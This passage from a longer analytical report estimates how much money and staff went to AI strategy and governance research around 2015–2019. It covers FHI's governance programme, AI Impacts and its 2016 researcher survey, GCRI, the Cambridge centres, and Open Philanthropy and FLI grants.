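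The core team is a better measure of effort than the affiliates, who had other employers. For example, GovAI's list of affiliates' publications for 2019 includes OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, because Brundage, one of its seven authors, was affiliated with both organisations.

#### Income

GovAI named four funders in its 2018 report and gave amounts for all but the Leverhulme Trust. It had received $276,000 from FLI. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund had awarded another $250,000, a grant that GovAI shared with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. FHI as a whole had received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

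The FLI money probably came from a 2018 grant round. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) describes $2 million for ten projects on keeping artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial, and $276,000 would be about 14% of that. GovAI's report does not show how much of the shared grant GovAI controlled, or over how many years it could spend either grant. The two grants total at most $526,000 and were not the programme's full budget, because GovAI also drew on FHI's general funds.

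Judging by staff numbers, the governance programme cost roughly £350,000 to £600,000 a year at its 2018 size. FHI expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017. Spread over 24 people, that is £54,000 each, or about £350,000 for the programme's 6.5 full-time people. Spread over the 11 researchers in the updates for the first half of that year, it is £118,000 each including support costs, or about £590,000 for the programme's five researchers.

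### What the governance team produced

The central document of 2018 was Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. It sets out the overall problem of governing AI, collects questions whose answers could prove pivotal, and points readers to published work on each. The agenda is conceptual, and it was meant to give new researchers something to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done the same for machine learning researchers two years earlier with a list of technical problems. Researchers could test answers to many of those problems by experiment, but they cannot do this for questions about how rival states will behave once AI is far more capable, so they must rely on models, historical cases and present-day evidence.

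Zhang and Dafoe gathered some present-day evidence by surveying 2,000 Americans with the polling company YouGov. They asked about automation at work, international cooperation, how much people trusted various organisations to develop and regulate AI, and which governance problems seemed most important. They aimed for breadth over depth because there was little earlier research on public attitudes to AI. An overwhelming majority thought AI should be carefully managed. In a later report for the Brookings Institution, Zhang added that the public disagreed about how to regulate particular uses, such as police facial recognition and social media algorithms. This work is empirical social science. It can help show which policies voters might accept, but not whether those policies would reduce the risk from advanced AI.

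The Windfall Clause, a policy proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI developers promise in advance to share a substantial part of their profits with the world if transformative AI ever brought them an extremely large part of the global economy. Suppose a company promises 20% of any annual profit above $500 billion. It would owe nothing in an ordinary year and $80 billion in a year when its profit reached $900 billion. The case for asking early is that, for a company that puts the chance of such a year at one in a thousand, the promise has an expected cost of $80 million for that year, whereas the same promise made after the windfall would cost the full $80 billion.

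A company with so much power might ignore its promise. O'Keefe addressed the general problem in a separate report on agreements that must survive a period of upheaval. He accepted that transformative AI could make earlier agreements useless or even harmful, and proposed tools from legal theory for designing more durable ones. The Windfall Clause is conceptual work. GovAI credits it with inspiring a programme on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profits.

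Most of the team's other output was conceptual too. The 2018 report summarises ten pieces of research and teaching material. Two are clearly empirical: the survey of AI experts that FHI researchers ran with AI Impacts in 2016, and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy, which includes an index of national AI capabilities. Seven are conceptual or use formal models, and one is a reading list. For 2019, GovAI lists 11 main reports and academic works, including a doctoral thesis. Two present the survey of Americans, three draw mainly on history or policy documents, and six are conceptual. The empirical share of the 2019 list is 18%, or 45% if the three works based on history or policy documents count as empirical. None of the work on either list involved training or testing an AI system.

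A simple count of these publications would exaggerate the team's output. The 2018 and 2019 lists both contain Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and a paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe on attack and defence, first as manuscripts and then as journal articles. At least five of the conference papers listed for 2019 appear again on the 2020 list. Bostrom's paper could also be counted as FHI macrostrategy, and the expert survey could be counted as the work of AI Impacts.

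Publications also understate the team's governance work, because time spent giving advice leads to few papers. GovAI's *About us* describes the centre as actively advising governments and industry leaders. Dafoe spoke to a European Parliament subcommittee in 2018, and Ding gave evidence on Chinese AI to the US Congress in 2019.

### Dividing a mixed institute

FHI's early funding had even less to do with AI than its later grants. According to Sandberg, about 60% of its funding in 2005–2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models created a risk for the whole industry. This money funded neither AI strategy nor technical AI research, but it was part of FHI's budget in the first years Farquhar's estimate covers.

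Grants specifically for AI could also pay for both kinds of work. In 2015 FLI awarded Bostrom $1.5 million for the Strategic AI Research Centre. Classifying grants by title would count all of this as strategy, but the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) hired two people under the centre that year, Brundage to work on policy and Leike on machine learning. If their posts cost about the same, the money spent on them was split about evenly between strategy and technical research.

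Open Philanthropy's general support was harder to divide by purpose. Its 2017 grant of about $2 million paid for part of the governance programme, and FHI said additional funding would go to machine learning, technical safety and AI strategy. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) lists AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy as the purposes of the much larger July 2018 award. The largest parts were a training programme under Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research and the governance programme. The grant page gives no amounts for these, and Open Philanthropy later had to guess how much of its FHI money went to governance.

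The total to divide is also uncertain, because part of the award was conditional. Open Philanthropy lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years (roughly $17.5 million at the time), close to the £13.3 million that GovAI and Sandberg report. It had committed only $12,250,810 of the maximum, with the rest depending on successful hiring, and it revised the amount several times. The committed amount is the safer figure to use.

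Staff numbers can be used to divide such grants between research areas, assuming that researchers in each area cost about the same and shared the support staff equally. The resulting figure is lowest if no macrostrategy counts as work on advanced AI and highest if all of it does.

| Strategy share by number of researchers | July–September 2016 | July–September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy only, of all researchers | 3/11 = 27% | 6/14 = 43% |
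| AI strategy and macrostrategy, of all researchers | 6/11 = 55% | 9/14 = 64% |
| AI strategy only, of AI strategy and technical research | 3/7 = 43% | 6/9 = 67% |
| AI strategy and macrostrategy, of both and technical research | 6/10 = 60% | 9/12 = 75% |

A reasonable range for the strategy share of the whole institute is therefore about a quarter to two-thirds. The lower end is too low because it leaves out macrostrategy, where some people also worked on AI. In the spring of 2017 Ord ran a forecasting exercise on AI timelines, and Cotton-Barratt led a workshop on how to respond if AI advanced much faster than expected. The upper end is too high because it counts research on extraterrestrial life as strategy work on AI.

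Reclassifying one researcher can also change the figures noticeably. FHI listed Eric Drexler under AI safety, and he did some technical work on inputs designed to fool machine learning systems. But his main project became *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that advanced AI might be many specialised services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Moving him to AI strategy raises the broadest 2017 share of the whole institute from 64% to 71%.

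If strategy's share of the $12.25 million commitment was between 27% and 64%, it amounted to between $3.3 million and $7.8 million. Even the higher figure leaves more than $4 million for other work. These shares are less reliable for 2018 than for the years they come from, because the new training programme took in young researchers from many fields. The dollar figures also describe money promised rather than spent. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent because the university's Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process hires and later stopped them altogether.

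The staff counts also suggest that Farquhar, whom FHI listed among its researchers in early 2017, counted too much of the institute as strategy. Four of the ten researchers outside biosecurity were doing technical work in late 2016. If a third to two-fifths of the money he listed for FHI paid for technical work, strategy's share of the field in 2016 falls from 23% to about 16% or 17%.

In 2019, the governance team had 7 researchers, about 18% of FHI's roughly 40 staff. That is a low estimate of the strategy share, because the 40 include support staff and the 7 exclude Bostrom and others in macrostrategy. If researchers were the same fraction of staff as in 2016 (11 of 24), FHI had about 18 researchers, and the governance team made up close to 40% of them. That is similar to the 43% for AI strategy in late 2017, so the governance programme seems to have grown roughly in step with the rest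 of the institute.

### Independence and closure

The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many of FHI's other researchers left over the following years. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a closing statement quoted by 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024), FHI blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Timelines Wiki also mentions the controversy over an offensive email Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, which resurfaced in January 2023, nearly three years after the freeze began.

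## AI Impacts and the smaller strategy groups

AI Impacts was the only group that specialised in forecasting. For most of the period it had one or two part-time researchers and less than $100,000 a year, and it never reached the size of FHI's governance team, which had seven core researchers by the end of 2019. A few other groups outside FHI studied AI strategy alongside other subjects.

### AI Impacts' money and staff

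Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Grace had written a report for MIRI in 2013 on how quickly algorithms had improved in six domains. AI Impacts kept close ties to MIRI, which handled its money.

*New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, July 2015) announced two grants. FHI gave $8,700 for work until September 2015, and FLI gave $49,310 for the following year. Together they would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The FLI grant came from a round that shared about $7 million among 37 teams, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. AI Impacts received 0.7% of that money, roughly a quarter of the average award of about $190,000.

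The project's limited fundraising also helped keep it small. Grace wrote that it no longer urgently needed support, and at the end of 2016 it was still not looking for more. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) records that the funder nevertheless gave it $32,000 that December to work on "strategic questions". In June 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $100,000 over two years, paid through MIRI.

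| Period | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to September 2016 | about $50,000 | one part-time researcher |
| 2017 | about $60,000 | part-time researchers, number unknown |
| 2018 | about $90,000 | two part-time employees |
| 2019 | $316,398 | at least four researchers, hours unknown |

The first row assumes that AI Impacts spent the FLI grant on schedule and had little other income. The jump in 2019 followed successful fundraising. By late 2018 the project had just over $400,000 in hand and planned to quadruple its budget and hire several people.

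The four grants from FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy add up to $190,010, but AI Impacts spent about $466,000 in 2017–2019 alone. At least $276,000, more than half of that spending, must therefore have come from elsewhere. AI Impacts lists the Centre for Effective Altruism, the company Fathom Computing and private donors among its past and present supporters.

Even with that money included, AI Impacts accounted for less than 1% of the field's spending. Its $60,000 in 2017 was 0.7% of Farquhar's total for that year and about 3% of strategy spending. Farquhar listed only $0.02 million for AI Impacts, which matches the FLI grant alone, spread over the years by his usual formula. In 2019 AI Impacts spent the equivalent of 0.8% of the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for AI, and MIRI spent 19 times as much as AI Impacts.

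Some organisations with other main purposes also did forecasting. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the computing power used in the largest AI projects had been doubling every three to four months. Ryan Carey of FHI then argued, in a guest post for AI Impacts, that costs were rising too fast for the trend to last more than another three and a half to ten years. No budget lists this work as forecasting, so total spending on forecasting was higher than AI Impacts' spending, though probably still small. If OpenAI had employed one full-time forecaster in 2017, at the $300,000 that Farquhar assumed for an industry researcher, forecasting would have been only about 4% of the field's spending.

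### The 2016 survey of researchers

Much of AI Impacts' research examined premises that other people's arguments about AI relied on. Grace considered 11 arguments for expecting a sudden jump in progress around the time AI reaches human level, and found them generally unconvincing. She also estimated when hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost no more than a human worker. She gave a 30% chance that this had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. The group also discovered an error that seriously weakened an earlier study's finding of no significant difference between experts' and non-experts' forecasts of AI.

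The project's best-known work is a survey of machine learning researchers, which Grace and John Salvatier carried out with researchers from FHI and Yale. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, replied.

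People with strong views may be more likely to answer a survey like this. To limit the problem, the team kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of nonrespondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This makes a large demographic bias unlikely, but the two groups may still have held different opinions about AI.

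The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives 10%, their combined forecast is 50%.

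The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Respondents disagreed widely. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

Wording made an even larger difference. The team asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% only after 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. The two answers should be close together, because it is hard to see which jobs such machines could not do.

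The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents estimated the chance of an event within 10, 25 and 50 years, while others named the years by which its chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers either way, but the first form produced later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a repeat of the comparison in 2023, the forecast chance reached 50% after 34 years with the first form and 17 with the second. In 2016 the team had no good evidence about which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two. The figure of 45 years therefore depends partly on the survey's method.

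The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run result of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted research to reduce the risks of AI to have more priority than it had, while 12% wanted it to have less. People working on AI safety could use these answers to argue that their concerns were not eccentric, whatever they thought of the forecast dates.

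Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research in the news and online, ranked the paper 16th among the most discussed papers of 2017. AI Impacts was then spending about $60,000 a year. That budget did not cover the survey's full cost, since three of the five authors worked elsewhere, but probably few projects in the field drew so much attention for so little money. Open Philanthropy later gave AI Impacts $345,000 for an expert survey, more than the group's total spending in 2019.

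In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

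### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. Its staff worked from different places, and its budget was closer to AI Impacts' than to FHI's.

| Year | GCRI spending, all risks |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $98,000 |
| 2016 | about $170,000 |
| 2017 | about $117,000 |
| 2018 | about $140,000 |
| 2019 | $250,000 |

The institute's spending fell in 2017 after grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended. In 2018 Baum was the only full-time researcher, and a second full-time staff member joined in 2019. The institute wanted to raise $1.5 million over three years to employ its three main researchers full-time, and a donation at the end of 2018 provided $250,000 of that.

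GCRI's work on AI was nearly all strategy. Baum surveyed projects around the world that were trying to build artificial general intelligence and recorded how far each had engaged with safety. Barrett and Baum applied a standard method of risk analysis to superintelligence, breaking a catastrophe down into the events it would require. Baum also argued that describing AI development as an arms race could damage efforts to build a culture of safety.

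The institute published at least as much on other dangers, including nuclear war and asteroid impacts, as on AI. Three of nine pieces of research from 2018 were about AI. They covered political uses of scepticism about superintelligence, ways to counter misinformation on the subject, and a disagreement between two experts about the risk. If spending was proportional to publications, the institute spent about $47,000 on AI that year.

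GCRI and AI Impacts are too small for this uncertainty to affect the field's totals much. Replacing Farquhar's figures for the two groups with their entire budgets raises the strategy share from 23% to 25% in 2016 and from 24% to 25% in 2017, even though this counts GCRI's work on asteroids as AI strategy.

Some donors wanted both AI Impacts and GCRI to grow. Adam Gleave won the 2017 donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all the money goes. He gave part of it to each group. He was impressed by AI Impacts' work but doubted that the group could expand, and he advised GCRI to publish less and aim for higher quality.

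### The two Cambridge centres

The University of Cambridge had two larger centres, whose budgets are much harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn, Martin Rees and Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, but it hired no one until 2015. It spent £789,000 in the 2017–2018 financial year and £801,000 the year after. Each is roughly $1 million, more than four times what AI Impacts and GCRI together spent in 2018.

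It is hard to work out how much of this went to AI. In late 2018 CSER published a report on its previous six months, which listed four areas of research: biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. AI's share of the work in that report varies widely depending on what one counts.

| What one counts | Work on AI |
|---|---|
| Research areas | 1 of 4 |
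| New researchers, by planned subject | 0 of 3 |
| Expert workshops | 5 of 5 |
| Papers in a special journal issue, by title | 0 of 15 |

None of these is a good measure of spending. The new researchers were to work on foresight about extreme technologies, biological risks and food security, but they joined staff who already worked on AI. Only three of the 15 papers had authors at CSER. The workshops count as AI only in a broad sense, since one was about cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems and another about propaganda, each in light of advances in machine learning. The rough 2017 figure of a little under half is well inside the table's range.

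Some of CSER's AI work was formal theory rather than strategy. Price and Yang Liu studied whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own choices while it is still deliberating, and CSER helped run a series of workshops to encourage decision theory research that could make AI safer. Other work was about near-term AI. Shahar Avin jointly led *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI, and contributed to an ethics framework for start-ups. Researchers from FHI and OpenAI also worked on the misuse report, so three organisations could list it as their own.

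CSER is large enough that the classification of its budget affects the overall strategy share. Counting a quarter of its 2017 budget as strategy raises Farquhar's figure for that year from 24% to 26%, and counting all of it raises the figure to 31%.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence presents the same problem, with even less financial detail available. Timelines Wiki dates its founding to 2015. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded £10 million for the centre, and CSER helped to secure the money. If spread evenly over ten years, the award would fund about £1 million ($1.3 million) of work a year. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 included only $0.50 million for the centre, which he classed as ethics. Counting the full $1.3 million as strategy instead would raise that year's strategy share to about 35%.

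Much of the centre's work was on the ethics of AI already in use or close to it, so counting all of it would be too generous. In May 2018, for instance, researchers from both Cambridge centres led a programme on trust in AI at a United Nations summit. But leaving the centre out would miss some work on advanced AI, such as the forecasting research of Zoe Cremer, a visiting student there in 2018–2019 who studied models of progress in AI.

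CSER listed Cremer as a new research affiliate, although she was based at the Leverhulme Centre. She worked there with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also led a CSER workshop on measuring progress towards general intelligence. The Leverhulme Centre co-organised that workshop. Adding together the two centres' lists of people and events would therefore count some of them twice.

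## What funders' grant records show

Funders' records cover 2018 and 2019, years for which the groups' own budgets are incomplete. The most useful record is a footnote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), by Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated grants for the funder. It lists the grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, with his guess at how much of each served that purpose.

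### How Open Philanthropy classified its grants

Muehlhauser's definition of AI governance covered both companies and governments, and included research and efforts to get good ideas adopted. His main concern was transformative AI, but recipients didn't have to share it. A grant could qualify because of what the funder hoped for, even if the recipient worked on more immediate problems.

He put each grant into one of three bands: less than 35% for governance, 35–90%, or more than 90%. He called these figures "just guesses" and chose the cut-offs for convenience. The bands still set limits on the total. If L, M and H are the sums of money in the low, middle and high bands, the amount for governance lies between

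0.35M + 0.90H and 0.35L + 0.90M + H.

A grant of $100,000 in the middle band, for example, adds $35,000 to the lower bound and $90,000 to the upper one.

The list has 20 grants from 2015 to 2019. The funder's published record of each grant gives the amount.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Share for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | $1,186,000 | under 35% |
| 2016 | George Mason University, for Robin Hanson | $277,435 | over 90% |
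| 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | 35–90% |
| 2016 | FLI | $100,000 | under 35% |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | 35–90% |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 35–90% |
| 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | under 35% |
| 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | over 90% |
| 2017 | Yale University, for Allan Dafoe | $299,320 | over 90% |
| 2017 | Center for a New American Security | $260,000 | over 90% |
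| 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | under 35% |
| 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 | under 35% |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours | $510,000 | under 35% |
| 2018 | FHI, for Allan Dafoe | $429,770 | over 90% |
| 2018 | Center for a New American Security | $400,352 | over 90% |
| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | over 90% |
| 2018 | FLI | $250,000 | under 35% |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | 35–90% |
| 2019 | CSET, Georgetown University | $55,000,000 | over 90% |
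| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | $4,795,803 | under 35% |

Apart from CSET's, the grants in the high band were small, and most supported one or two scholars. Open Philanthropy paid the economist Robin Hanson to spend three years analysing a future in which advanced AI builds up steadily from many pieces of software and no single actor controls it. It also made two gifts to Yale to cover Dafoe's move to Oxford and two research assistants, and continued that support once he was there. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes a plan by two law professors to hire two fellows for three years.

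Other recipients worked closer to government. Good Ventures, a foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy, lists the Wilson Center grant as support for AI policy seminars in Washington. Two grants to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, supported outreach by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy (Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security* and *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*). Danzig's outreach covered technological risk in general, and Open Philanthropy filed both grants under global catastrophic risks instead of AI, so "over 90%" may be too high.

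The middle and low bands contain organisations with several purposes. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) covers preliminary work on policy questions at a digital rights group. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* describes online research and career advice for talented graduates, only some of whom would go into AI policy.

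Muehlhauser also said he found it hard to choose goals for this work because he often could not tell whether reaching one, such as tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, would help or harm in the long run. For example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs twice as much. He had met this problem more often in governance than in some other areas, such as technical work on AI alignment. He therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, and programmes that brought capable people into the field.

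### Bounds by year

The next table applies the formula to each year, in millions of dollars. It estimates spending by dividing each grant evenly over its stated term, starting with the year of the award. Grants without a stated term count entirely in the year they were awarded. The 2015 FLI grant supported projects of up to three years, so the table spreads it over three.

| Year | All listed grants | Governance, commitments | Governance, spending |
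|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.19 | 0–0.42 | 0–0.14 |
| 2016 | 0.61 | 0.33–0.52 | 0.16–0.47 |
| 2017 | 34.19 | 12.39–29.83 | 4.55–11.04 |
| 2018 | 14.34 | 1.14–5.87 | 4.99–12.33 |
| 2019 | 59.80 | 49.50–56.68 | 14.06–23.07 |
| Total | 110.12 | 63.36–93.32 | 23.76–47.05 |

Commitments jumped in 2017, fell by at least four-fifths in 2018, and jumped again in 2019. Muehlhauser wrote that annual spending fluctuated greatly with staff time and with the opportunities the funder happened to find. Two awards, to OpenAI and CSET, explain nearly all of these changes. They total $85 million of the $110 million, and make up 95% of the lower bound and 88% of the upper bound.

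| Grants counted | Commitments, 2015–2019 | Spending, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 63.4–93.3 | 23.8–47.0 |
| All except OpenAI | 52.9–66.3 | 13.3–20.0 |
| All except CSET | 13.9–38.3 | 13.9–36.0 |
| All except both | 3.4–11.3 | 3.4–9.0 |

Small gaps in the list hardly matter by comparison. The list omits a 2017 grant of $1,125,000 that Open Philanthropy records among its awards to 80,000 Hours, and its 2019 grant of $100,000 to FLI. If both belong in the low band, like the other grants to the same recipients, they add nothing to the lower bound and at most $0.4 million to the upper one.

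The 18 smaller grants still matter for Farquhar's estimate because strategy spending in 2017 was so low. He published his forecast in February 2017, before the UCLA gift and the first Danzig grant, and guessed $0.10 million for Dafoe's group at Yale. Replacing that guess with the Yale gifts and adding a year of the other two grants raises his strategy total from $2.14 million to about $3.1 million, and strategy's share from 24% to 31%. The share would rise less if new technical grants also arrived that year.

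### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI was a non-profit when it first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the resulting grant of $10 million a year for three years, with no equity in return. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

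Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money would fund. It thought organisations at the forefront of AI research would be essential to making safety work respectable and to shaping policy discussions if transformative AI came soon. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more research on alignment, intensive analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

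Under Muehlhauser's range, between $10.5 million and $27 million of the OpenAI grant went to governance. It is hard to believe that OpenAI spent that much on governance, since Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in technical AI research. Even the lower bound comes to $3.5 million a year, which is well above Farquhar's 2017 forecast for all strategy work in the field. At the $300,000 he assumed for an industry researcher, that would pay for almost 12 people working full-time on governance.

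The band makes more sense as a guess about where the benefits would come from. A board seat gives a funder influence over how an AI developer runs itself, which fits Muehlhauser's definition of governance, but it doesn't fund strategy research. Farquhar had classified OpenAI's safety team as technical and valued it at $0.45 million for 2017, so a tally using his categories would count none of the grant as strategy. Counting all $30 million as technical safety research would also be wrong, because much of it probably supported general AI research, which belongs in neither category.

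The figures without OpenAI therefore give a better estimate of the money spent on strategy work. OpenAI did some governance work, such as its policy for releasing GPT-2, but a modest allowance for that work changes the estimate little. If 5% of the grant paid for it, the estimate would rise by $1.5 million over three years.

### Whether the Georgetown centre belongs in the count

Almost all of CSET's work was governance work of some kind. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes CSET as a new think tank on national and international security and emerging technologies, starting with AI. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence community. Other founding staff had worked at the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. They planned to assess technological developments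 worldwide, especially in countries of interest to US policymakers, to brief those policymakers, and to train people for policy jobs.

None of these aims refers to superintelligence or existential risk, so Farquhar's rule would probably have excluded CSET. Part of CSET's remit is also outside AI, and its training programme is closer to pipeline building than to research.

Open Philanthropy's reasons were much closer to those of the AI safety community. It filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. It believed that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, a criticism it took from a report by Danzig. Superior technology does not prevent accidents or the "emergent effects" of a whole system rather than any one part, such as an arms race or pressure to strike first before losing the ability to strike. Open Philanthropy thought some of the most important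 risks from advanced AI were of these kinds, and that well-advised officials could reduce them. It also considered Matheny unusually attentive to the risks of new technology.

Open Philanthropy, GovAI and CSET also had personal links. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then a research affiliate of GovAI. Muehlhauser had investigated the CSET grant, so he knew its purpose well when he later placed it in the highest band, but he was also classifying a grant he had helped to make.

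Open Philanthropy funded CSET to reduce risks from advanced AI, so the grant should count when measuring how the field's largest funder divided its money. An estimate of how much work people did explicitly on advanced AI should exclude it, because recipients' own descriptions of their work matter more there than a donor's hopes.

Whether grants are counted when committed or when spent matters even more for CSET than for other recipients. Spreading its first grant evenly over five years gives $11 million for 2019, which is probably too high because the centre had only just begun to hire. That figure is more than MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI together spent that year. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, well before the first grant's five years were over, which suggests that most of CSET's growth came after 2019.

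Open Philanthropy's position had also shifted considerably by the time it made the grant. It repeated Karnofsky's 2016 worry about premature regulation, but it now saw the grant as the best chance it could expect for some time to fill one of the field's most important gaps.

### Governance as a share of Open Philanthropy's AI grants

The 20 grants alone don't show what share of funding went to strategy, because the list omits awards with no governance purpose, including those for purely technical research. 80,000 Hours' three-year average of $40 million a year implies that Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2017–2019 totaled roughly $120 million at most. That average probably includes the grants to both OpenAI and CSET, since Open Philanthropy filed both under risks from advanced AI.

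Dividing the lower bound for governance in those three years by this total gives a minimum share. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Treatment of the two large grants | Governance, lower bound | AI grants, 2017–2019 | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as Muehlhauser classified them | 63.0 | 120 | 53% |
| All of OpenAI's grant is technical | 52.5 | 120 | 44% |
| Only the first year of CSET's grant counts | 23.4 | 76 | 31% |
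| CSET is outside the field | 13.5 | 65 | 21% |
| CSET is outside the field and OpenAI's grant is technical | 3.0 | 65 | 5% |

Two classification decisions thus lower the minimum from about half to a twentieth. With the upper bounds for governance, the first row rises to 77% and the last to 16%. These upper figures are less reliable because they include parts of grants to FHI and 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy filed under other causes, and 80,000 Hours may not have counted those as AI grants.

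The last row is the closest match to a count of researchers, because it omits money that bought a board seat and money for a think tank that had barely started. It also treats the whole OpenAI grant as technical safety research, which understates governance's share. Without OpenAI in the total, the minimum share is 9%.

### The missing macrostrategy

Measuring only the share of grants that went to governance leaves out much macrostrategy, most of all at FHI. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) that it knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, called *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of the subject so far. Yet Muehlhauser placed this grant in the band for governance shares under 35%.

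The two judgements are compatible because FHI's book-length arguments about how advanced AI might develop are strategy work, but most of them do not concern laws or institutions. According to Open Philanthropy, FHI also had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy in early 2017. The much larger award described in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* came after the governance programme had started, but the award also had other purposes.

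By staff numbers, strategy made up 27–64% of FHI's research. Applying that share to both grants, which total $14.2 million, gives a rough correction of $3.8 million to $9.1 million for strategy. Muehlhauser's range allows between nothing and $5.0 million for governance. With OpenAI and CSET left out, the correction changes the 2015–2019 commitments as follows.

| Measure | Lower bound | Upper bound |
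|---|---|---|
| Governance, by Muehlhauser's bands | $3.4 million | $11.3 million |
| Strategy, with FHI divided by staff | $7.2 million | $15.4 million |

These figures are commitments, and FHI spent its money slowly. It planned to put £1 million of the £1.62 million it received in 2017 into reserves so that it could offer jobs without waiting for the next grant.

Muehlhauser's figures already include some macrostrategy and forecasting. Hanson's project is in the highest band, although it analysed scenarios for a world with advanced AI and so was closer to macrostrategy or forecasting than to governance. AI Impacts, which specialised in forecasting, is in the middle band. Muehlhauser's priorities included research on how AI may develop over time, so he seems to have counted such work when it could inform governance decisions. The correction therefore applies mainly to FHI, and would be too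 large if applied to every grant.

### The two FLI grant rounds

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded grants in open competitions in 2015 and 2018. Its records are useful because they cover both technical and strategy projects. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the size of the first round, and FLI later published the amount for every project in the second.

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
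| Money awarded | $7.1 million | $2.0 million |
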